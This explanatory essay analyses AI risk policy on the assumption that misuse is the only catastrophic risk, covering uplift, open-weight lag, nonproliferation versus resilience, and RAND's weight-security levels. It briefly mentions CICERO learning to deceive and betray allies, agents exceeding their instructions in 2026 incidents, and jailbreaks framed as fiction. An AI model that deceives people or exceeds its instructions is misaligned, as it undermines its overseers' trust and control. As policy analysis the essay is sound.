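# Safety research and policy if misuse were the only catastrophic risk from AI

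## What a misuse-only view of AI risk assumes

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence concerns harms on the scale of an engineered pandemic, a crippled power grid or a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Researchers usually sort the causes by where the harmful aim comes from. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to cause serious harm, as when a terrorist gets a chatbot's help with a pathogen. In misalignment, an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend and checking that they do, has dominated discussion of existential risk from AI, according to *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes.

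The misuse-only model assumes that AI is never misaligned. It does what its users ask, so catastrophe can come only from human aims. Few people who write about AI believe this in its pure form, but the assumption is useful for showing which priorities depend on the risk of misalignment. For example, a funder who pays for better safeguards on AI models, research on detecting deceptive AI, and screening of DNA orders can use it to work out which of these grants would still make sense if AI turned out to be obedient.

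The misuse-only view assumes that the AI follows its user's instructions as the user meant them. It also assumes that the AI has no aims of its own, whether acquired in training or formed while carrying out a task, and that only humans intend catastrophes. These assumptions don't limit the AI's capabilities, so it could be a mediocre assistant or far better at virology than any living virologist.

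Because of the phrase "in the sense the user meant", the misuse-only model excludes a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible takes the order literally and commandeers the world's resources. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, class this as misalignment in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They count a system as misaligned when it acts against the intent of its developer or user, even if it carries out the command as given.

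AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, and a model that refuses is not doing what its user asks. The supposition that AIs do as they are told still holds if refusal counts as obedience to the developer who set the rule, much as a bank's software follows the bank when it blocks a customer's transfer. On this reading, the AI serves whoever has the final say over its instructions, who may not be the user, and much of misuse policy is about who that should be.

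A misuse-only view makes some risks impossible by assumption. An AI with no aims of its own has no reason to deceive the people who test it. Loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, cannot happen either, since an order to halt always works. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, sorts catastrophic AI risks into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, and the misuse-only view excludes the last category. CAIS's examples of rogue AI risks include CICERO, a system that Meta trained to play the board game Diplomacy honestly but that learned to make false promises and betray its allies.

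A misuse-only view of AI risk still covers ChaosGPT, though it looks like a rogue AI. A month after OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, a developer used it to run an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) whose stated goal was to destroy humanity. According to CAIS, the agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and tried to influence people through tweets, but lacked the ability to do more. Because a person gave the agent its goal, this was misuse, and it would have been misuse even if the agent had succeeded.

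Other harms remain possible under this supposition, but the analysis leaves them out. Accidents are the clearest example. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in use it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which partly reveals the answer. Nobody intended to harm patients, and the software had no hidden purpose. The analysis also leaves out slow social harms, such as entrenched discrimination, job losses and the decline of the free press, because they can happen without anyone intending a catastrophe.

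The misuse-only model covers only part of each of CAIS's remaining groups of risks. The organizational risks include the theft of an AI system by malicious actors, which the model covers, and laboratory-style accidents, which it does not. The AI race group includes "flash wars", in which automated weapons escalate a minor clash before anyone has decided to fight. The model leaves out a flash war that no commander wanted, which is a real drawback of such a clear-cut definition.

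### Weights, safeguards and uplift

A current AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers adjust the weights over a long training process until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a service the developer controls, an arrangement known as structured access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

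Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account rules meant to stop harmful use. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, for example by presenting the request as a scene from a novel. A successful jailbreak lets the user, rather than the developer, decide what the model does. Someone who has the model's weights hardly needs a jailbreak, because filters, monitoring and accounts all run on the developer's servers. A downloaded or stolen copy comes without them, and its new owner can train the refusals away.

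Even when a model's refusal behavior is intact, it works only if the model can detect that a request is harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords. An attacker collects details about an employee, has a model write a persuasive message and then uses whatever password comes back. Each step on its own looks like ordinary office work, and the model asked to write the email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. An AI can therefore fully obey both its developer and its user and still take part in a crime.

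Two further terms measure how much a model matters to an attacker. Uplift is how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing tools. Invented figures show the difference. Suppose 1,000 people seriously attempt some attack over a decade, and 0.1 percent of them would succeed with textbooks and search engines: one success. A new model raises the rate to 0.5 percent, which means five successes and an uplift of 0.4 percentage points over the textbooks. But if a free model already on the internet gives 0.4 percent, the new one adds only 0.1 points, or a single extra success. In general:

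expected extra harm = number of attempts × (success rate with the new model − success rate with existing tools) × damage per success

A model's marginal risk depends heavily on what it is compared with. Each release can add little risk relative to the last one while the rate climbs far above where it started. The formula also holds the number of attempts fixed, though a tool that makes success more likely may well lead more people to try.

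*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by Narayanan and Kapoor at the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, defines the offense-defense balance as the question of whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. Their main example is the fuzzer, a program that finds flaws in software by feeding it large amounts of malformed input. Fuzzers have outperformed human experts at this for years and are free to download, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the internet's early years went worse for defenders, when teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline, and that AI might upset the balance again.

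### Weak attackers and powerful ones

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that "misuse" covers two threats with different remedies. Destructive capabilities could spread to people who are now too weak to do much damage, and people who already have a great deal of power could gain more.

The usual example of a weak actor is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed commuters with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It also made a serious effort to produce biological weapons but failed because its members lacked the skill. The worry is that a capable AI would give the next such group that skill. Shlegeris points out that this is a large problem only where the capability favours attackers, because otherwise the same AI would strengthen defenders.

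The concern about powerful actors is that a government could use AI to watch its whole population, or that the head of an AI company could use the company's best model for private ends, up to seizing power. In one dispute, the Pentagon sought access to the leading model of the AI company Anthropic for any lawful purpose. Yascha Mounk, interviewing the policy analyst Dean Ball for the magazine Persuasion, described domestic political surveillance as one of the major sticking points over the restrictions on use. Ball noted that American law already bars the government from directly collecting citizens' private data without a warrant, except in extraordinary circumstances. The government also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as a worrying sign of state control over AI. The dispute is about which uses to permit and does not prove abuse, but it shows that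 the state itself can be the customer whose use is in question.

Safeguards against misuse by a cult do little to prevent misuse by a state. Refusals, filters and identity checks protect a developer from its users, and they are much less effective when the person giving the order can also change the rules. They could still hinder a chief executive plotting something flagrant, who would need a version of the model without refusals, because a company can put checks around access to that version. Ordinary abuse of office, such as closer surveillance of dissidents, would probably never trigger such a check. Shlegeris complains that people defend work on misuse by pointing to terrorists and then talk as if it dealt with dictators too, so that the more dangerous half of the problem, misuse by the powerful, gets too little attention.

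### Who comes near the assumption

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known writers whose view resembles the misuse-only model. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning a tool, like electricity and the internet, that people can and should keep under control without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because a new method must first become a product and then find its way into firms, habits and laws. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reduces this to the causal claim that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so institutions can step in at many points. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject "superintelligence" as a coherent idea, at least as writers on AI usually conceive it, and compare AI with humans who use AI, but the misuse-only model doesn't depend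 on either of these positions.

In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they acknowledged that their argument for slow change does not cover misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to adopt anything. For catastrophic misuse, they rely instead on defenses outside the model, preferring resilience to nonproliferation.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research can help find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth. Whether it would hit was already determined, and better measurement would settle the question. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it reflects events that have not happened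 yet. The asteroid analogy is open to question, since whether future AI systems misbehave depends partly on design and deployment decisions that nobody has made yet, which seems closer to the nuclear case. Narayanan and Kapoor still don't assume that the risk is zero. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem to work on, and they expect defenses such as hardened infrastructure to help against misaligned AI as well as against criminals.

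They also differ from the misuse-only model by addressing harms it sets aside. They analyze accidents separately, and if AI is normal technology, they consider systemic harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power far more important than the catastrophic risks. Some of these systemic harms would count as misuse if a ruler pursued them deliberately, but others are what they call the current path of capitalism and need no malicious actor. They leave out military AI altogether, whereas the Center on Long-Term Risk ranks war as perhaps the most worrying form of misuse. The Center also defines misuse more broadly than the model does, including reckless deployment by people who mean no harm.

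Their position has since moved further from the misuse-only view. After a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still see the incidents as primarily a security problem, and would put additional funding into controlling agents before aligning them. But agents would not need controlling if misuse were the only catastrophic risk.

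Other sceptics hold roughly the same view. In the Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two longtime critics of environmental doomsaying, who disclaim any expertise in AI, see little evidence that agents act of their own volition and fear what governments, non-state actors and criminals could do with the software. Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, was blunter in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, telling Mounk that extinction by AI is a made-up risk on a par with an alien landing, while biological warfare is a real one. But he would not rule out extinction by AI categorically, and Narayanan told Mounk in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people research them. Someone who strictly held the misuse-only view would have no reason to spend anything on checking whether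 an AI obeys, but Kapoor and Narayanan now want more funding for methods of keeping agents under control.

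## Deciding whether to restrict AI or strengthen what attackers target

If misuse were the only catastrophic risk from AI, a government would have two broad ways to prevent a catastrophe. Nonproliferation keeps dangerous AI capabilities out of most hands, and resilience makes society harder to harm and quicker to recover. A government could do some of both, but they compete for money and political effort. The right balance depends on the steps an attack requires and on how long restrictions on AI can last.

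### The attack as a chain of steps

Someone who wants to cause an epidemic has to learn how to make the pathogen, get hold of the materials, produce enough of it and release it effectively. Failure at any step ends the attempt, so the chances multiply:

expected attacks = number of would-be attackers × chance of gaining the knowledge × chance of getting the materials × chance of producing the weapon × chance of releasing it

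Each chance applies only to attackers who completed the earlier steps. The product of these chances is the success rate in the earlier formula for expected extra harm. The table gives an example in which every number is invented.

| Step | No AI | AI widely available | AI available, materials screened | AI restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Materials | 10% | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
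| Production | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Release | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Successes among 1,000 attackers | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

An AI that teaches well raises the number of successful attacks from one to four. Suppliers can bring it back to one by screening customers so that materials are four times harder to get, without any change to the AI. Restricting the AI has the same effect, but only while the restriction lasts.

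In this example, an AI that only taught people could never cause more than five successes, because knowledge cannot rise above 100 percent. If the AI also coached people through the laboratory work and raised the production step from 10 to 30 percent, there would be 12 successes, and the same screening would reduce them only to three. Much of the argument about AI and biological weapons therefore depends on whether AI helps only with information or also with skills that people normally learn in the laboratory.

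Averages can mislead here because screening might stop nearly every amateur but do nothing about one well-funded group that makes its own DNA. If the AI drew in 2,000 attackers instead of 1,000, the screened column would show two successes.

The comparison also depends on how long the restriction lasts. Suppose the 1,000 attackers are spread evenly over ten years, so that the AI adds 0.3 successful attacks a year, or three over the decade. A restriction that holds for six months prevents 0.15 of them. Screening that takes two years to set up prevents 2.4 over the remaining eight. A restriction that held for the whole decade would prevent all three.

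### How long a restriction lasts

The best available measure of how long restricting a closed model can delay attackers is the lag between closed and open-weight models. Once attackers can download a model with the same capabilities, keeping them away from the closed one achieves little.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap on an index that combines many tests of general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, gives an estimate of around three months for October 2025.

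In hacking, leading open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. The lag was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 separate security tasks, graded from novice to expert, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. AISI also tested the models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

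The newer figures are similar. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The security firm Lyptus Research had earlier estimated the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Individual tests give a wider range of answers. ExploitBench asks a model to turn known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders, succeeded in 56. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, so the lag on this test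 was between four and five months. In November the security firm A Security found that two Chinese open-weight models matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding flaws planted in web applications (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*). But A Security tested no Anthropic model and ran all the models inside its own attack software, so the result does not show that the lag has disappeared.

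Other evidence suggests that the lag is longer. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable at it than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, still fell far short of the leading models.

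A lag of four to seven months is a reasonable working estimate for hacking. None of these measurements covers biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. The lag also depends on when a few companies, most of them Chinese, choose to publish strong models, and it could grow quickly if they began to hold them back.

### The argument for nonproliferation and Toner's reply

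The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, reconstructs the case for nonproliferation in five steps:

1. AI is advancing quickly, including in coding and in scientific research.
2. At some point it could make massively harmful attacks, such as hacking critical infrastructure or releasing a new pathogen, much easier.
3. The world has enough people with bad intentions that some of them will try.
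4. Society cannot reliably stop such attacks today, and a single success could kill thousands or millions.
5. So the only way to manage the risk is a strict regime that prevents widespread access to these models.

Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts the first four steps of the argument and rejects the fifth. The first four establish that the knowledge stage of an attack is getting easier and that the later stages don't yet stop enough attackers, but it doesn't follow that knowledge is the only stage a government can make harder.

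Her example of the nonproliferation view is a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. To keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, they propose tracking advanced chips so that they don't spread, securing the weights of dangerous models, and building safeguards into the models. They discuss rivalry between states in a separate section, where they propose deterrence.

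Toner objects that preventing terrorism requires controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox, and that this gets harder every year. The cost of reaching any given level of ability falls steeply after someone first reaches it, while the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising. Chip controls can work for the frontier, meaning the most capable systems of the moment, because a frontier model needs a world-class computing cluster. Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. Inspectors would start with a few enrichment plants and end by investigating anyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

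Recent data support her premise. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. In AISI's hacking tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, both at advertised prices.

Toner proposes that governments prepare defenses during the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and its becoming widely available, which she calls the adaptation buffer, instead of trying to deny access indefinitely. During that time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. To defend against hacking, governments could help infrastructure operators rework their security and build the newest models' abilities into defensive software. To defend against biological threats, they could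 screen orders for dangerous materials, stockpile protective equipment, and expand disease monitoring and vaccine production. She offers these ideas as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new models private for a while, so that openly available equivalents arrive later. Researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biological work, so that preparations can start sooner. She therefore supports some nonproliferation, as long as its purpose is to buy time.

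Toner doesn't promise that this will work. The buffer could be too short if several new threats arrive within a few years, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines smarter than themselves. That limit wouldn't matter if misuse were the only catastrophic risk. Toner also suspects that some people who call for nonproliferation fear an AI takeover at least as much as terrorism but find terrorism more respectable to talk about. Without the risk of a takeover, they would lose that motive, and a permanent regime would have to be justified by its protection against human attackers alone.

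### Why Kapoor and Narayanan expect enforcement to escalate

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also favor resilience, but their main concern is what nonproliferation would do to government. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these conditions a measure meets, the stronger the justification it needs. Limits on which models a company may release meet the second condition because they burden toolmakers and their lawful customers.

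They think nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If one technical breakthrough makes powerful models cheap to train, a country that relied on nonproliferation has no other defense. In the invented example, the chance of success at the knowledge step jumps from 20 to 80 percent, and the expected number of successes rises from one to four overnight. A government could instead have halved the chance of success at each of the three later steps. Then, even with the AI freely available, the expected number of successes would be 0.5, and it would rise only to one if one of these defenses later failed entirely.

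Their second argument is that enforcement has to escalate. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly, but enriched uranium is hard to obtain, which made the rules somewhat enforceable. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and the methods for building it are well known. They see chip export controls as a modest measure, but a weak way to keep dangerous capabilities from the public, because open-weight models and paid access to frontier models make those capabilities available within a few months at most. To actually block access, a government would also have to restrict open-weight models and paid access, through licenses that gave officials continuing power over what companies may release. The next powerful digital technology would then prompt calls for the same controls.

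The US government tried something similar with encryption software. It imposed export controls, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption code. Courts and later administrations rolled most of this back, and online banking now depends on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge a counterexample: terrorism with dynamite led to a lasting expansion of federal surveillance, which the public accepted.

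The escalation argument works well against permanently denying access to a model, but less well against delaying it. A government that wants defenders to have a model six months before everyone else doesn't need to license every developer in the world. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, saying that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time. They press advocates of restriction to say where they would stop, for instance whether they would ban open-weight models or limit where AI researchers may travel. This is a fair demand, because officials may want to keep a power that was meant to be temporary.

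### Replies on behalf of restriction

The strongest objection to the resilience view is that governments may fail to carry it out. Resilience requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, utilities and local governments to change how they work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who advocate resilience, admit that the US federal government's record on it is underwhelming. By contrast, a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. In the invented example, if screening has only an even chance of coming into force, the expected number of successes rises from one to 2.5.

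Hospitals show the difficulty of strengthening targets. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the view of Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI risk nonprofit SaferAI, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. He concludes that companies should not publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.

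But restriction also needs a capable government. A strict regime would have to cover foreign developers, many small companies and every copy of a model already in circulation. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of frontier models reportedly does not include open-source models. Weak state capacity therefore favors restriction only if the restriction is narrow enough for a weak state to enforce.

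Another reply is that some attacks may be too fast or too cheap for society to absorb. Screening works when an attack takes weeks and passes through suppliers who can refuse an order, but it does much less against an attack that one person can carry out in an afternoon with an ordinary computer. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a case close to this. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes before it sends them to users. Researchers at Epoch had GLM-5.3 work out from the published fixes which flaws they repaired and build attacks on browsers that had not yet received them. It succeeded against six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, and someone using a vulnerable browser only had to visit a web page to expose their files. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers until users receive it, so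 a buffer that ends when the fix is written is too short.

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), veteran internet security engineer Eric Rescorla considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI, since they can turn to open models, and he wants policy to focus on the downstream effects. But he also thinks AI currently favors attackers over defenders in cybersecurity and may continue to do so for some time. If he is right, resilience is the only strategy available against skilled attackers, and it will work poorly at first.

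The last reply is that a few months may be decisive. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that these defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. This is the closest thing to a real test of an adaptation buffer. But it is Anthropic's own account of its policy, published in a post about a competitor's product, and the figure counts vulnerabilities found, not fixed.

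Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, doubted that the head start mattered so much. Shortly before a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, he wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been more or less fine. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a step change. His evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after the release of GLM-5.3. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after the disclosures, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous about it, and he doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software. The disclosures don't settle the matter, because defenders who use AI to find and report flaws also produce a surge of disclosures.

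Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same systems could fend off millions of other attacks. Papadatos calls this claim overstated. If Delangue is even partly right, a restriction that also covers defenders loses some of its benefit.

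### When each strategy wins

The attack chain gives a rough way to price a delay:

attacks prevented by a delay = extra attacks per year × the shorter of the delay and the time until defenses are ready

If the capability causes 0.3 extra attacks a year, a six-month delay prevents 0.15 attacks, whether defenses take six months, take two years or never arrive. Delay after the defenses are ready prevents no further attacks. If they never arrive, the higher attack rate continues after the delay for as long as the capability is available.

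A delay is worth more than this if defenders can use the restricted model to finish sooner. Suppose early access shortens the two years of work to 18 months. That prevents another 0.15 attacks, which doubles the benefit. Early access helps most with software, because the same AI that finds a flaw can help to repair it. Software has a large backlog of old flaws, so the first months after a hacking capability spreads are probably the most dangerous, and a short restriction avoids the worst of that period. For hacking, a short restriction and urgent repair together look better than either alone, provided the repairs reach users.

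The case for resilience is stronger in biology, at least while an attack still requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make these requirements harder to meet however good the models become. Many of the measures would be useful even if no terrorist ever used AI, since disease monitoring and vaccine capacity also help against natural epidemics. But biological defenses take years to build, and a lag of a few months leaves time for only a small part of the work, which is a reason to start before the capability appears.

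Nonproliferation is the better strategy when a dangerous capability depends on something scarce and visible, only a few developers can reach it, and the later steps of an attack can't be defended against. Nuclear weapons come close to meeting these conditions. An AI capability might meet them for a while if it needed an enormous cluster to run as well as to train. But the cost of any fixed capability falls over time, so a planner would need evidence that a particular capability is an exception.

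The hardest case is an attack so cheap, fast and deadly that one success is too many. Resilience that still left one expected attack per decade would be a failure, and a six-month delay would hardly matter. Toner notes that some people in AI safety have proposed totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to such technologies. If misuse is the only catastrophic risk, planners have a specific reason to be wary of that answer, because a state that could watch every computer and laboratory would have the power that makes misuse by governments so dangerous.

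## Keeping model weights from being stolen

Briefly restricting a dangerous model gains time only if attackers cannot steal it in the meantime. People who work on misuse often consider weight security the key to prevention, because a thief avoids every refusal, filter, account ban and identity check, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one, because the thief avoids the cost of training. RAND (2024), a US research organization that studies security policy, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the model's design, which RAND considers harder to protect than the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

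The linchpin claim can be written as a product:

attacks prevented by keeping a model closed = extra attacks per year × years until an open equivalent exists × share of attacks that safeguards block × chance that attackers don't get the weights

In the invented example, a restriction lasting half a year prevents at most 0.15 attacks. If safeguards block 80 percent of attacks and the weights have a 70 percent chance of staying out of attackers' hands, the figure falls to 0.084. If theft is certain, it falls to zero, however good the filters are. The claim that security is essential is right in that sense, but safeguards are just as essential, because the restriction also prevents no attacks if the weights are secure but every attacker can jailbreak the service.

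Whether stolen weights spread further depends on who steals them. A criminal gang might sell copies, while an intelligence service has good reason to keep its copy to itself. That copy may still be stolen, since RAND's examples of organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security include several US intelligence agencies.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, meaning ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. Four of the categories concern ordinary digital security: running unauthorized code, abusing passwords and other credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and similar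 covert access, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and bribing, blackmailing or planting staff. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these vectors in the real world.

Defenders are in a worse position against weight theft than against a biological attack, which they can stop by blocking any one step, because a thief may need only one category of attack to work. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the nine categories gives an attacker a 5 percent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 37 percent. Closing one category completely lowers this only to 34 percent, while halving the chance in all nine lowers it to 20 percent. Adding a second layer of defense against each category that also fails 5 percent of the time would lower it to about 2 percent, provided the two layers fail independently. This shows why RAND warns that investment against one category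 doesn't make up for a gap in another, and why its higher security levels require more independent layers.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources and matches each with a security level that should probably stop it. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
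| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that makes copying harder, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
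| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network for weights outside production use, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The step from SL3 to SL4 is large because states have methods that other attackers lack. RAND's experts thought that eight of the 38 attack vectors were probably beyond the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. At SL4 a company has to build its most important protections into specialized hardware, because it can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points.

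One such protection is a limit on how fast data can leave, which works because frontier models are so large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out at most 100 kilobytes a second, copying the whole model takes more than seven months. By then an open-weight equivalent would probably exist. But 100 kilobytes is only about 18,000 words of answers each second, and a popular service may need to send more. RAND reports a heated debate over such limits, which some experts call incredibly useful and others call ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

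The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would secure a system against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND derived the levels from interviews and records of past attacks, so they are informed judgments about which measures would stop which attackers. A company that meets the SL4 list therefore can't be sure of keeping a state out.

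### Preparing for SL5

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. The SL5 Standard, first issued in May 2026, starts to turn SL5 into requirements for AI data centers. It covers what takes longest to arrange: building facilities, buying hardware and developing an organization's own security abilities. A company cannot quickly rebuild a finished data center or replace chips whose suppliers it never checked. The standard aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and argues that this requires starting now. Some of its requirements come close to government-grade security, and it notes where companies may eventually need the government's involvement.

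*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project with a similar goal. About 50 people from AI companies, data center operators, chip suppliers and national security are working on ways for American AI companies to put SL5 security in place within three to six months of deciding to. That could still be too slow if a company waited until it had trained a dangerous model. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind in hacking, so the company could finish just as attackers gained a free alternative to its model. To avoid this, it would have to decide before it knew what the model could do.

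Outsiders can only estimate how close companies are today. The institute says that current best practice does not reach SL5 and that companies probably won't reach it before AI can automate AI research. AI Lab Watch, a site that criticizes AI companies' safety practices, estimated from companies' published policies that they planned only SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI. It judged OpenAI's "High" security standard to be about SL2 or slightly better, but found the wording too vague to be sure. Google DeepMind recommended levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's capabilities, but did not commit to them. Anthropic said it had implemented a standard meant to stop most attackers, but the standard excluded some insiders and state programs that specifically target the company. These are one critic's readings of what companies promised, and they don't establish what any company has built. Anthropic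 has also rewritten its policy since.

In April 2026, letters released by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) asked nine technology and AI companies how they guard against Chinese espionage and whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models. At the end of September, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their defenses (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters). Khanna warned that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead. None of the companies immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

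Alper notes that few cases of weight theft are known. RAND counted one or arguably two leaks of a leading model, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. This record is weak evidence that security works. The national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, and most long-running intrusions last for years before anyone notices. Khanna's question is therefore useful, even though the companies can report only the attempts they caught.

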